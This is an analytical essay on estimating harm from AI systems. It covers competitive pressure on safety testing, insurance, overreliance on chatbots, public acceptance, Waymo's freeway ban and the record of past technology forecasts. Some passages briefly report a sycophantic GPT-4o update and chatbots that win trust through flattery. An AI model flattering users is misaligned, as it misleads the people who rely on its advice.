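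Safeguards have drawbacks. For example, a model may refuse to help a security researcher who has a good reason to ask about malware. If criminals can easily switch to another model, the refusal still inconveniences the researcher but prevents little crime. A careful company that loses most of its users to a careless one may not have made anyone safer either.

The argument against counting only the harm a release adds is that each company's release becomes part of the next company's baseline. Suppose one company drops its safeguards and causes 100 additional harms a year. A second company can then drop its own and add only 10, because most people who want to do harm are already using the first company's system. If the first company restores its safeguards, most of these people move to the second, and the total falls only from 110 to 100. While both companies lack safeguards, each can truthfully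 say that restoring its own would prevent only 10 harms a year, although restoring both would prevent 110.

Assessors can also easily overestimate what people can already do in practice. Grok's image editor made sexualised deepfakes far more common because X has a large audience, but an assessor might have expected it to add little because websites for making them already existed. To estimate marginal risk, an assessor has to compare how many people will use each tool, which again requires predicting uptake.

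The argument for relaxing safeguards is strongest when criminals already use an equally convenient alternative, and weak when a rival has only announced one. Even in the strongest case, it supports changing a particular safeguard rather than reducing testing, because the company needs tests to know whether its model is more dangerous than the rival's.

### Pressure on testing time

A company that releases first gains customers, while other people bear much of the harm from a poorly tested product. This gives companies a motive to test less, though they may not act on it.

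The Financial Times reported in *OpenAI slashes AI model safety testing time* (2025) that OpenAI had recently given staff and outside groups only days to evaluate new models, compared with six months for GPT-4, released in 2023. People familiar with the matter blamed competitive pressure. One person who had tested GPT-4 said that some dangerous capabilities were found only two months into testing.

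OpenAI replied that it had made its evaluations more efficient, partly by automating tests. This could well be true, because a computer can run in an afternoon tests that once took people weeks, and the number of useful tests matters more than the number of days. But automation helps least with dangers that nobody has thought to test for, and the tester's account of GPT-4 suggests that people sometimes need months to find these.

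The report relied on anonymous sources and covered one company, so it is good evidence that testing periods got shorter at OpenAI but weaker evidence that competition was the cause. A better test would compare how long several companies spent testing before and after a rival's release.

Competition can make a product's risk harder to assess by shortening testing, even when the product itself is unchanged. If the product passes every test, having run fewer tests leaves a higher upper bound on its failure rate, which makes the risk estimate less certain.

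### What insurers are willing to cover

Insurers lose money if they underestimate a risk and lose customers if they overestimate it, so their decisions are useful evidence of whether AI risk can be priced. In *Insurers retreat from AI cover as risk of multibillion-dollar claims mounts* (2025), the Financial Times reported that AIG, Great American and WR Berkley had asked American regulators for permission to offer policies that exclude AI-related liabilities. AIG said it had no plans to use its exclusions at that time. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, prepared optional generative AI exclusions that insurers could use from January 2026.

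Other insurers do sell cover. Munich Re has insured the performance of individual AI models since 2018, under contracts that pay out if a model falls short of an agreed standard. Such contracts are easiest to write for a system like the skin clinic's mole sorter, which has one job and a measured error rate.

Shared errors are much harder to insure than unrelated ones. Suppose an insurer has 10,000 business customers, each with a 1% chance per year of losing $100,000 because of an AI error. The expected cost is $10 million a year. If the errors are unrelated, the insurer will usually pay between $8 million and $12 million a year. If the customers all use the same model and all fail together, the insurer has a 99% chance each year of paying nothing and a 1% chance of paying $1 billion. An executive at the insurance broker Aon told the Financial Times that the industry could absorb a loss of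 several hundred million dollars at one company but not thousands of losses from the same mistake.

An exclusion does not prove that a risk can't be estimated, because the insurer may be waiting for courts to decide who is liable, or may want to sell AI cover separately at a higher price. An insurer can also sell a policy without a good estimate of the total harm, because most policies limit the payout. If it will pay at most $1 million, it needs to know only how often it will have to pay and can ignore any damage above that amount.

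## How public acceptance and rejection change the harm

An insurer that covers a chatbot's mistakes has to guess how readily customers will believe them. Acceptance, or whether people actually use or tolerate a system, affects the risk estimate through uptake and reliance. Higher uptake multiplies the system's harm. Higher reliance can increase the harm if people follow bad advice, or reduce it if they follow good advice they would otherwise have ignored.

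The symptom chatbot handles a million consultations a year and gives wrong advice in 1% of them. If half of the users follow its advice, and wrong advice harms one in ten of those who follow it, the result is the provider's original estimate of 500 harms. Suppose also that in another 4,000 consultations the chatbot correctly tells someone to see a doctor at once, and that half of these people come to harm if they ignore that advice. Without the chatbot, all 4,000 would have stayed at home, and 2,000 would have come to harm.

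| Users who follow the advice | Harms per year if 1% of advice is wrong | Harms per year if 3% is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1,800 | 2,200 |
| 50% | 1,500 | 2,500 |
| 90% | 1,100 | 2,900 |

If 1% of the chatbot's advice is wrong, more trust reduces harm, but if 3% is wrong, the chatbot does more harm than having no chatbot, and more trust increases the harm. Users would do best to follow only the right advice, but many use the chatbot because they can't tell right advice from wrong.

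### Too much trust and too little

Parasuraman and Riley (1997), in *Humans and Automation*, called these two failures misuse and disuse, and engineers still use those names. Misuse is overreliance on automation, which can lead people to stop monitoring it properly. Disuse is neglecting or underusing it. "Overreliance" is the clearer term for the first failure, because "misuse" could be mistaken for criminal use.

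Overreliance on automation and underuse of it are both old problems. In 1995 the cruise ship Royal Majesty drifted off course for at least a day and ran aground because its navigation system had malfunctioned and the crew trusted it. Operators in some paper mills rejected automatic controllers that could have helped them. Dzindolet, Dawe and colleagues note in *A Framework of Automation Use* (2001), a US Army report, that research has often found both problems.

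Parasuraman and Riley write that false alarms commonly cause disuse of automation. These false alarms often occur because designers did not consider how rare the condition was when they set the alarm's threshold. The sepsis model at Michigan, for example, raised about seven false alarms for every correct one. Parasuraman and Riley also warn that the use of automation is hard to predict because individuals differ widely and factors such as trust and workload interact.

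Recent experiments have also found overreliance on language models. *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* (2026) studied how people worked with a model that researchers had seeded with plausible false information. The 77 participants answered a quiz, summarised an article and planned a trip, according to *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026). Those who relied on the model most tended to skip the task details and copy whole paragraphs. Some hesitated and asked follow-up questions but still adopted the false answer, so a provider can't assume that doubt will protect users from false information.

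People can also get too little from a good model. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, gave 1,298 people in Britain descriptions of medical situations. Language models identified a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases when tested alone. People who used the same models did so in fewer than 34.5% of cases, no better than a control group using their usual sources. Some participants left out important details, and some did not take up a correct suggestion. Testing only the models would have greatly overestimated how much they helped people.

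Reliance can do harm even when the system is switched off. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help find precancerous growths during colonoscopies. In examinations without the AI, the doctors found these growths in 28.4% of patients before its introduction and 22.4% afterwards. The study was observational, so something else may have changed as well, but a loss of skill is a plausible explanation for the drop.

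Providers have some, but limited, influence over how much users rely on AI advice. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes that studies disagree about how explanations affect this reliance, but several studies found that telling users how uncertain an answer is helps them notice unreliable advice. A general disclaimer is probably too weak, since *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* cites a randomised trial in which warnings that "ChatGPT can make mistakes" failed.

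Safety claims can encourage overreliance. Bahlmann, Felix and Hahn, in *Vertrauen in KI-basierte Mobilität* (Trust in AI-based mobility), warn that drivers who believe a partly automated car can't crash may drive less carefully, which could cancel out the safety gain.

### Models that predict acceptance

Researchers have tried since the 1980s to predict whether people will use a new computer system. The best-known attempt is the technology acceptance model, which Davis (1989) set out in *Perceived Usefulness, Perceived Ease of Use, and User Acceptance of Information Technology*. People are more likely to use a system if they believe it will improve their work and take little effort to use. These beliefs shape their intention to use the system, which then shapes their use.

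Davis found that perceived usefulness mattered more than ease of use. In one study, its correlation with people's reported use was 0.63, compared with 0.45 for ease of use. (A correlation of 0 means no linear relationship, and 1 means a perfect one.) In a second study, perceived usefulness correlated at 0.85 with the use people predicted for themselves. This higher figure is weaker evidence than its size suggests, because people who have just praised a program are likely to say they will use it.

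A better test compares people's intentions with their later behaviour. For *User Acceptance of Computer Technology*, Davis, Bagozzi and Warshaw (1989) gave 107 people a one-hour introduction to a word processor and asked whether they intended to use it. The correlation between their intentions and their use 14 weeks later was 0.35, which means intentions accounted for about 12% of the variation in use (the correlation squared). When the researchers asked again at the end of the 14 weeks, the correlation was 0.63, or about 40% of the variation. By then people knew the program and had formed habits, but an assessor has to predict use before people have that experience.

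A later model, presented in *User Acceptance of Information Technology* (Venkatesh, Morris and colleagues, 2003), also included the influence of other people and whether users have the necessary equipment and support. It accounted for about 70% of the variation in people's intentions to use a technology, but intentions only partly predict behaviour. Webb and Sheeran (2006) combined 47 experiments from many fields that had changed people's intentions, and found that behaviour changed only about half as much, measured in standard deviations.

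Even a strong correlation between how useful people find a system and how much they use it would not let a provider predict how many users to expect. If a phone maker installs a chatbot on every handset, everyone's use might rise fivefold while the correlation stays the same. The models also don't predict whether people will check the answers. They depend on whether a system seems useful, and a flattering chatbot can seem useful while giving poor advice.

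### Opinion surveys and actual use

Surveys of public opinion are even less reliable for predicting how much people will use AI. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (AP-NORC, October 2026) found that 64% of American adults held that view and only 8% thought AI was developing too slowly. *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive about AI* (Our World in Data, November 2026) compared five surveys, and all five had the result in the title. In one poll, 73% were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. Yet ChatGPT has passed a billion weekly users worldwide.

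*Deezer-Ipsos Survey* (Wendel, 2026), which covered 9,000 people in eight countries, found that trust in AI had fallen slightly over the past year while use had risen. Only 17% said they trusted AI, but 84% had used it at least a few times, up 12 percentage points, and 49% used it at least weekly, up 13 points. An assessor who inferred low use from low trust would have greatly underestimated how many people used AI.

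These answers are consistent. Someone can think AI is developing too fast and still use it to write a cover letter. Others use AI because their employer requires it, or because it comes with a search engine they already use. Reluctant users may rely on AI less than enthusiastic ones, but a question about general trust in AI doesn't measure how often someone checks a particular answer.

Opinions also differ by country and can change quickly. In the same survey, 61% of Brazilians agreed that AI could be a valuable tool for making music, compared with 35% of all respondents. The share of Americans who agreed fell by 17 points in a year, to 37%. Surveys might predict political pressure for new rules better than they predict private use, since voting, unlike using a chatbot, involves giving an opinion.

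### AI-made music on Deezer

A large supply of AI-generated content doesn't guarantee that people will use it. Wendel (2026), in *AI music toggle lets users filter content*, reports that Deezer, a French streaming service, receives nearly 90,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day, up from about 10,000 in early 2025. On peak days they make up more than half of all uploads. Yet they account for only 1% to 3% of streams, a range unchanged since April, according to The Star's *AI-generated music now makes up 44% of new songs on Deezer* (2026).

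AI music's low stream counts on Deezer don't show that listeners have rejected it, because Deezer labels the tracks and keeps them out of its recommendations and editorial playlists. Most new songs by unknown human musicians would probably get few streams under those conditions too. In a blind test for Deezer's 2025 survey, 97% of people could not tell two AI songs and one human song apart. The Star contrasts Deezer with Spotify, where AI-generated bands get millions of streams without any disclosure of how the music was made.

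Many people also don't know that they are listening to AI-generated music. In the 2026 survey, 74% of streaming users thought their playlists contained no fully AI-generated music. Deezer then checked the libraries of more than 53,000 people who joined from other services in October, and found at least one such track in 57% of them. The two groups were different people, and one track among thousands doesn't show enthusiasm for AI music. Still, the gap is large enough to suggest that many listeners are mistaken.

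Much of the harm from AI-generated music doesn't depend on whether listeners like it. Deezer found that up to 85% of the streams of AI-generated tracks in 2025 were fraudulent, which usually means that software plays a track repeatedly to collect royalties. If that share still held, real people's listening to these tracks would be as little as 0.15% to 0.45% of all streams. Unless the service detects the fraud, it takes money from musicians even if every listener dislikes AI music, so an assessor who estimated the harm from listeners' tastes would miss it.

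Deezer sells its detection software, so it benefits when AI music looks like a serious problem. The software can also miss tracks because people can bypass it (Michigan Public, 2025). Still, the figures are good evidence that uploads, listeners' opinions and actual listening don't always match.

### The retirement of GPT-4o

Acceptance can also weaken a safeguard by making a model harder to withdraw. OpenAI was able to withdraw its flattering April 2025 update to GPT-4o before people had got used to it, but removing the whole model was harder. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in ChatGPT in August 2025, so many users protested that it restored paying customers' access to GPT-4o within days.

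OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, and users protested again. OpenAI said that only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day, which would be roughly 800,000 people out of more than 800 million weekly users. The percentage understates how many people liked GPT-4o, because users without a subscription could no longer choose it. OpenAI said some subscribers had preferred the model's conversational style and warmth.

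An assessor could easily have overlooked the users who were attached to the system, because they were a tiny share of all users and their attachment would barely have changed an average satisfaction score. Yet a sudden withdrawal was most likely to hurt them. Heesen and colleagues rate a system as less critical when people can avoid it, but an attached user may feel unable to leave even if they are free to in theory.

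Withdrawing a faulty model can still be the right decision when users are attached to it. If the model causes 50 harms a month and sudden withdrawal would cause 100 harms among attached users, then after two months the withdrawal will have prevented as much harm as it caused, and after that it prevents more. Advance notice might reduce the 100, but the fault would keep causing harm during the notice period. Withdrawal may do more harm the longer people have used a model, so a provider that plans to remove a bad system later should not assume that removing it will do little harm.

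The protests over GPT-4o's retirement don't show how much harm the retirement did, because people who are upset about losing a model are more likely to post about it than people who barely notice. The protests also don't show that GPT-4o was good for the people who loved it, since a model that agrees too readily can be pleasant to talk to.

### Waymo and the Californian freeways

A regulator can reduce uptake even when customers like a product. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, had driven 220.6 million miles without a human driver by March 2026. According to Waymo, its cars were involved in 0.71 injury crashes per million miles, 82% fewer than the 3.91 for human drivers in the same areas. *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles parcourus* (Loupia, 2026) reports that the company later extended the comparison to 271 million miles and estimated 841 fewer injury crashes.

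Waymo has an interest in these figures, but it publishes the underlying data and has described the method in peer-reviewed journals. Its cars sometimes drive with nobody inside, which makes injuries less likely. This probably explains little of the gap, because crashes that set off an airbag also fell by 82%, and airbags work in empty cars too. An independent study gives some further support, with 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers*.

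On 5 November 2026, three of Waymo's driverless cars entered an active construction closure on Route 101 in California. The next day, another tried to get past highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic, and a video of it spread widely on social media. On 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways, as Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026) reports.

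The department attributed the ban to "recurring incursions" into zones where people and equipment were at work. KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* adds that similar incidents on 18 May had already led to restrictions and corrective action. The incident in the video contributed to the order, but the department's statement concerned what the car did, not the public's reaction to the video. Officials may still have felt some public pressure, but their published reasons are enough to explain the decision.

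The ban doesn't contradict the 82% figure either, because Waymo's comparison covers only surface streets. Waymo says it has not yet driven enough freeway miles for a separate freeway comparison. Crash statistics would also miss the incidents at the construction closure, which according to Waymo caused no collisions or injuries, even though driving among road workers puts them in danger.

Whether the ban reduces harm depends on how people travel instead. By Waymo's figures, replacing a million of its surface-street miles with average human driving would add about 3.2 injury crashes. The increase would be about 6.6 in San Francisco but only 1.5 in Phoenix, where human drivers crash less often. There are no comparable figures for freeways, so nobody can tell from these whether keeping Waymo off freeways will prevent injuries or cause more.

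In 2021 Grunwald told acatech that not everyone would get into a self-driving car. He said people trust ordinary cars because they have experience with them and because manufacturers, workshops and inspectors vouch for them, but they had no such experience with self-driving cars, which also lacked a trustworthy seal of approval. Waymo now gives more than half a million rides a week, according to Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (November 2026). Many people have clearly gained that experience, but they are the ones who were willing to try. Waymo still has to convince inspectors about freeway driving in California.

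### How reactions to an incident spread

Some incidents cause disruption far beyond their direct damage. Kasperson, Renn and colleagues (1988) tried to explain why in *The Social Amplification of Risk*. People learn about most dangers from others, such as journalists, scientists, officials and friends, who can make a danger seem larger or smaller when they pass the news on. People then act on what they have heard, for instance by avoiding a product or demanding new rules. These actions can affect even companies that had nothing to do with the original event.

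The usual example is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. Slovic (1987), in *Perception of Risk*, notes that nobody died in the accident and experts expected few if any later cancer deaths. Yet the accident led to stricter regulation, greater public opposition and heavy costs for the whole nuclear industry. A fault tree for one reactor could not have included those costs.

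The theory also covers attenuation, in which people play down a risk. An AI system that wrongly refuses thousands of small benefit claims may attract less attention than one robotaxi in a viral video, because each claimant sees only their own refusal and the claimants never meet. The harm can then continue for years.

Two commentaries from 1988 raised objections that matter for AI. Rip thought the framework focused too much on exaggerated risks and too little on neglected ones. Rayner objected to the metaphor of amplification, which comes from electronics, because it suggests that there is a true signal for society to distort. Assessors often lack a reliable estimate of a new AI system's risk, so they can't easily say that the public has exaggerated it.

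A strong reaction to a small incident can be reasonable. When three Waymo cars enter the same road closure, they do no direct damage, but the incident suggests that the fault is in software that other cars share. Someone who had thought such mistakes were extremely rare should now think them more likely. Slovic similarly observes that people take accidents involving unfamiliar technologies as a warning of worse to come.

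The theory is better at explaining a reaction afterwards than at predicting one. Thousands of videos of odd robotaxi behaviour never become news, and the theory gives a provider no formula for predicting which one will. An assessor can still use it to ask who would hear about a failure and what they might do next.

### Acceptance and acceptability

Even with a perfect forecast of acceptance, a regulator would not know whether to allow a system. That decision also depends on acceptability, meaning whether people ought to tolerate the system, given good reasons, and a regulator can't determine that from what people do.

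Starr's *Social Benefit versus Technological Risk* (1969) made the best-known case for using public acceptance to judge risk. He assumed that society had arrived by trial and error at a roughly acceptable balance between the risks and benefits of established technologies, so he used past accident figures to infer what level of risk was acceptable. He estimated that people accept about 1,000 times as much risk from activities they choose, such as skiing, as from those imposed on them.

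This approach has the advantage of using what people do instead of what they tell an interviewer. But it assumes that they knew the risks and had reasonable alternatives. Fischhoff, Slovic and colleagues (1978) tested the approach in *How Safe Is Safe Enough?* by asking 76 people about 30 activities and technologies. The participants generally thought existing risks were too high, although society had put up with them. They all belonged to one American civic organisation, so the result may not describe the whole public, but it does show that people can live with a risk without approving of it.

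Starr's assumptions fit many AI systems poorly. Listeners who don't know a song is AI-generated have not agreed to anything by playing it. Drivers in a German town where both petrol stations use pricing software can hardly refuse to pay its prices. A chatbot that wins people's trust by flattering them has helped create the acceptance that its provider might cite to defend it.

Starr's distinction between voluntary and imposed risks is still useful. A robotaxi passenger chooses the ride and gets to the airport sooner, while a worker repairing the freeway gets nothing from the trip and has no say in which cars come past. Full cars and satisfied passengers are therefore weak evidence that the risk to the worker is acceptable. Regulators also need to ask the workers, for example through their unions or a citizen panel.

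Public rejection of an AI system, like public acceptance, doesn't settle whether the system is acceptable. A false rumour may lead people to avoid a medical system that would save lives. People may also have a good reason that the error rate doesn't measure, such as wanting a human to tell them that they have cancer. A regulator has to find out people's reasons before deciding how much weight to give them.

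## How well the effects of new technologies have been forecast

People often welcome or reject a technology partly because of a forecast, for example that it will eliminate their job or help someone swing an election. How much weight a regulator should give such a forecast depends partly on how accurate earlier ones were. Researchers have checked hundreds of old technology forecasts, but most were about what a technology would be able to do, and far fewer were about how it would affect people.

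### Consequences a laboratory can test

Grunwald (2025), in *The epistemological status and cognitive limits of technology assessment*, distinguishes consequences that follow from a technology's design, and occur whenever anyone uses it, from those that depend on the situation at the time. For example, engineers can work out from the design of a petrol engine that it will emit carbon dioxide, and confirm this on a test bench before anyone sells a car. They can't test in a laboratory whether cars will draw people out to the suburbs, because that depends on incomes, fuel prices and roads decades later.

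Grunwald thinks the second kind usually matters more. The maker of pricing software used at German petrol stations could test how quickly the software responded to a rival's price cut, but whether drivers paid more depended on the rival's choice of software.

His essay appeared in a volume on the history of German technology assessment and cites nothing later than 1998, so he was probably not thinking of systems like chatbots. Chatbots make even the first kind of consequence less certain. Engineers can derive an engine's exhaust from its design, but they have to run a language model to see how it behaves and estimate how often it fails.

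Grunwald argues that an assessor who can't be sure of a forecast can't say how reliable it is either, because a statement about its reliability is itself a forecast. Someone would then have to estimate the reliability of that statement, and so on without end.

Taken strictly, this argument is too broad, because it would also apply to weather forecasts. Meteorologists who give a 70% chance of rain can check whether it rained on about 70% of such days. They have to assume that future forecasts will be about as good as past ones, but that assumption has worked well. Grunwald has a stronger argument when he says that each technology is usually a single case and that people learn from experience, so nobody can recreate the starting conditions and observe the effects again. A track record for technology forecasts therefore has to combine very different technologies.

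### Collingridge's dilemma

Waiting for evidence would avoid the need for a forecast, but the evidence can arrive after the technology has become hard to control. David Collingridge, a British researcher on technology policy, described this problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). Early on, people can still control a technology but don't know enough about its harms to justify doing so. By the time the harms are apparent, control has become "costly and slow". OpenAI had a mild version of this problem when it retired GPT-4o after users had grown attached to the model.

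In *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, Genus and Stirling complain that researchers often cite the dilemma but neglect Collingridge's answer to it. His answer was to choose technologies whose mistakes are quick to discover and cheap to correct, and to keep decisions reversible, rather than to seek better predictions.

Collingridge also thought that assessors could learn from similar decisions in the past. He studied nuclear power, high-rise housing, large irrigation schemes and the American space shuttle, and found common signs of a technology that would be hard to change. These included long lead times, large units, high capital costs and dependence on specialised infrastructure. An assessor can look for such signs before anyone knows what harm the technology will do.

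AI shows only some of these signs. A provider can change a chatbot on its own servers in an afternoon, but the data centres are large, expensive and specialised. Collingridge wanted the people whom a technology affects to have a say, but Genus and Stirling point out that he did not explain how to identify them in advance or give them real influence.

Kudina and Verbeek (2019), in *Ethics from Within*, respond to the Collingridge dilemma by looking for evidence after a technology leaves the laboratory but before it is widely used. They studied online discussions of Google Glass, glasses with a camera and a small display, to see how people were rethinking privacy. A technology can change the values by which people judge it, so even an assessor who correctly predicted that millions of people would wear cameras would not know how much the people around them would mind.

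Kudina and Verbeek call their approach a modest form of anticipation, which seems right. Google Glass never became popular with consumers, so nobody could check whether the early discussions of it were a good guide to later attitudes.

The second half of the dilemma also has exceptions. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article, divides control into technical competence, administrative capacity, legal authority and political support. A regulator that already has all four can act quickly even against a popular product, as California did when it barred Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways.

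Bengio and colleagues call a present-day form of this problem the "evidence dilemma". The abilities of general-purpose AI systems grow quickly, while evidence about their risks emerges slowly and is hard to assess. Governments that wait for conclusive data may leave people exposed to serious harm, but those that act too early may entrench measures that don't work. Collingridge worried mainly that technologies become hard to change, and Bengio and colleagues add that rules can too.

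Bengio and colleagues report that over half the population uses AI in some countries, but probably less than 10% does in much of Africa, Asia and Latin America. Governments of countries where few people use AI have more time to learn from the experience of others, though their own experience may differ, as the sepsis model's results did between hospitals.

### How often forecasts came true

The dilemma is less severe if people can learn much about a technology's effects early. *The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940* (Wise, 1976) is the best direct comparison of predictions of technical change with predictions of the effects of new technologies, and one of the oldest. It checked predictions that Americans made in those years and found that those about effects were significantly less accurate.

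Wise found that forecasters' general technical expertise was at best weakly related to their accuracy, and that expertise in the particular field was unrelated to it. Accuracy varied widely between fields, according to *Learning from Past Forecasts and Assessments*, part of a textbook on managing technology. Of the 22 forecasts about housing, 18% were right, compared with 78% of the 18 about new materials.

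Later researchers mostly studied forecasts of whether and when technologies would arrive. In *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?*, Albright (2002) reviewed 100 innovations that the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener had called "very likely" in 1967. In *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts*, Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues (2013) compared the accuracy of forecasts across methods and time horizons. In *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*, Kott and Perconti (2018) checked forecasts from the 1990s of what armies would have by 2020.

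| Study | Forecasts | What counted as success | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wise | American predictions from 1890 to 1940 | Fulfilled, or on the way to being fulfilled | Under 50% |
| Albright | 100 innovations expected by 2000 | A panel judged the forecast good and timely | Under 50% overall, about 80% for computers and communication |
| Fye and colleagues | 300 technology forecasts | The event happened close to the predicted date | 38–39% up to 10 years ahead, 14% beyond that |
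| Kott and Perconti | 81 military technologies expected by 2020 | A working system existed by then, with partial credit | 76% on average |

The gap between 14% and 76% comes partly from the scoring. Fye and colleagues allowed an error of 30% of the time horizon, so an event predicted in 1990 for 2000 had to happen between 1997 and 2003. Kott and Perconti gave credit for a technology that arrived at any time up to 2020. They also removed the forecasters' caveats and left out statements too vague to judge.

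Kott and Perconti's 76% is still impressive, but it came from ten scientists employed by the US Army who judged what technology existed. Kott and Perconti chose not to score adoption or impact, because these also depend on "market and competitive conditions" and, for weapons, on whether there is a war. Leaving those conditions out makes sense for an army deciding which research to fund, but an estimate of harm has to include them.

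A technology can exist long before it is commonplace, and a forecast may be right about the first and wrong about the second. *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (Mullins, 2018) gives the example of flying cars. A forecast that they would exist by 2010 came true, but a forecast that they would be commonplace by then did not. Estimating the risk of flying cars falling on houses would have required a forecast of how common they would be.

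Mullins' team checked 435 forecasts made at least ten years ahead, including many about population, energy and the economy. Every forecasting method did better than uninformed guessing, and forecasts of the economy were the least accurate. The team tried to build a model to predict which forecasts would be accurate, but could not. This gives Grunwald's argument about reliability some practical support. Knowing how often past forecasts were right helps an assessor judge roughly how far to trust forecasts in general, but is little help in picking out the accurate ones.

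Kott and Perconti describe two smaller studies that are more encouraging about social forecasts. In 1981, researchers predicted whether each of 18 developments in mental health care would happen, and 13 of the predictions had proved right 30 years later. Someone tossing a coin would do that well about 5% of the time. The TechCast forecasting project predicts when technologies will reach 30% adoption in industrialised countries, and found that its ten-year forecasts were typically off by one to three years. However, the assessors apparently relied on expert opinion to decide when a technology had reached 30% adoption.

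Forecasts about computers were more accurate than average in several of these studies, but some forecasts about AI have been wrong by years. In a 2022 tournament organised by the Forecasting Research Institute, the median forecast for when AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad was 2030 among experts and 2035 among forecasters with strong track records. AI systems reached gold-medal level in 2025. Anyone who based a risk assessment on either forecast would have expected five or ten more years to prepare than they had.

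All these studies also leave out technologies that nobody predicted, because they start with the predictions people made. Kott and Perconti call this a profound limitation of their own work. If forecasters made ten predictions and eight came true, their score is 80%, even if 20 other important things happened that none of them had mentioned. Harms that nobody predicted are the cases of ignorance, and a hit rate can't measure them.

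### What people expected of the telephone

It is easier to see how forecasts of effects go wrong by looking at a single technology. *Forecasting the Telephone* (1983), by the American political scientist Ithiel de Sola Pool, collects early forecasts about the telephone and compares them with what happened.

Alexander Graham Bell made one of the best forecasts of how the telephone would be used. In 1878, when most people thought of a telephone line as a link between two fixed points, he described wires running to homes and shops like gas and water pipes, with a central office to connect them. Journalists and reformers, rather than telephone companies or experts in policing, predicted that the telephone would defeat crime. People can summon the police more quickly by telephone, but burglars and fraudsters can also use it.

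Elon University cites Pool as saying that people also expected the telephone to further democracy, help grassroots organisers, let people move out of cities, and change marketing, politics and war. Many of these expectations look right, but some are so broad that it is hard to imagine them failing. Elon University notes that people later predicted nearly the same things about the internet. Forecasts that fit almost any new means of communication do not show much insight into the telephone.

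More specific forecasts could be right and still mislead by leaving out other effects. The telephone helped people and businesses leave city centres, but it also helped companies put thousands of office workers in skyscrapers, because staff no longer had to send every message by hand. A planner who knew only the first effect would have expected city centres to empty.

### Election deepfakes

Forecasts about AI and elections can now be checked against several rounds of voting. They mainly concerned deepfake videos and recordings of politicians. IEEE Spectrum reported in 2018 that researchers were betting on whether, by the end of that year, a deepfake of a political candidate would get over two million views before anyone debunked it. No deepfake met those conditions.

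In *Deep Fakes*, the American law professors Chesney and Citron (2019) warned that someone could release a fake just before an election, with enough time for it to spread but too little for the victim to disprove it. They also warned that politicians could dismiss genuine recordings as fakes. In January 2024, with elections due that year in many countries, the World Economic Forum's *Global Risks Report 2024* ranked misinformation and disinformation as the most severe global risk of the next two years. The ranking was based on a survey of nearly 1,500 experts.

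Something very similar to Chesney and Citron's scenario had already happened in Slovakia. Two days before the September 2023 election, a fake recording spread in which the leader of a liberal party seemed to discuss rigging the vote. His party lost, but nobody has shown that the recording caused the loss. In January 2024, thousands of New Hampshire voters received calls in which an imitation of President Biden's voice told them not to vote in the primary, which Biden still won.

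Reviews of the 2024 elections found far less AI-made disinformation than many people had feared. Sam Stockwell of the Alan Turing Institute, a British research centre, counted 16 viral cases of AI-made disinformation or deepfakes in the British general election, and 11 in the European and French elections combined. Meta said that AI content made up less than 1% of the misinformation its fact-checkers rated during major elections that year. Meta has an interest in a low figure, and counts of viral or fact-checked posts miss what people send each other privately. Even so, the results make it unlikely that a large amount went undetected.

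*We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) found no intent to deceive in 39 of the 78 cases it examined from around the world. Some campaigns, for instance, used AI to translate speeches. The paper estimated that people could have made each of the deceptive fakes without AI for no more than a few hundred dollars, by hiring an actor or a video editor. This is a strong argument that AI added little to what a determined trickster could already do, but a weaker one about large numbers of fakes, which would be expensive to make at a few hundred dollars each.

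Spending on promoting AI-generated ads was over 3,000 times as high in the US midterm elections of November 2026 as in 2024, according to a count by Poynter reported in *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads* (Nieman Lab, November 2026). That puts the 2024 figure below about $62,000, which is so low that better detection or labelling may explain part of the increase. About 90% of the ads came from groups affiliated with the Republican Party.

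Many of these ads were not deepfakes. *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads* (Fortune, October 2026) describes uses of AI ranging from replacing stock footage to fabricating a monologue by a Senate candidate in Texas. By 11 October, the Wesleyan Media Project had found 220 videos made at least partly with AI, and more than 70% of them did not disclose it.

The forecasters were partly right about the kind of harm, since people did make fakes of candidates and some released them just before a vote. But many warnings focused on foreign governments and anonymous pranksters, while the big spenders in 2026 were political groups buying ads. A rule that helps platforms find secret foreign accounts does little about ads that campaigns buy openly.

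The forecasts were more clearly wrong about the size of the harm, at least for 2024, than about its date. The 2018 bet was too early. The warnings for 2024 may have been too, but the spending in 2026 isn't enough to show it, because spending measures how widely campaigns showed the ads, not how many voters believed something false or voted differently because of it. If most of the $187 million went to ads that used an AI-made picture of a factory instead of a stock photograph, the predicted harm still hasn't arrived.

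### Forecasts that change what happens

The warnings about 2024 may themselves have helped prevent the harm. *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* (1948), by the sociologist Robert Merton, describes predictions that fail because people change their behaviour after hearing them. It also describes the opposite case, in which a prediction comes true because people act on it. Merton's best-known example is a sound bank that fails because depositors hear a false rumour that it is failing and all withdraw their money.

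Technology forecasts can fulfil themselves. Genus and Stirling explain that Collingridge saw this in energy planning. Planners feared shortages, so they made generous forecasts of electricity demand and built power stations to match. Consumers then used the extra supply, which made the forecasts look accurate, although smaller power stations or better insulation might have served people just as well.

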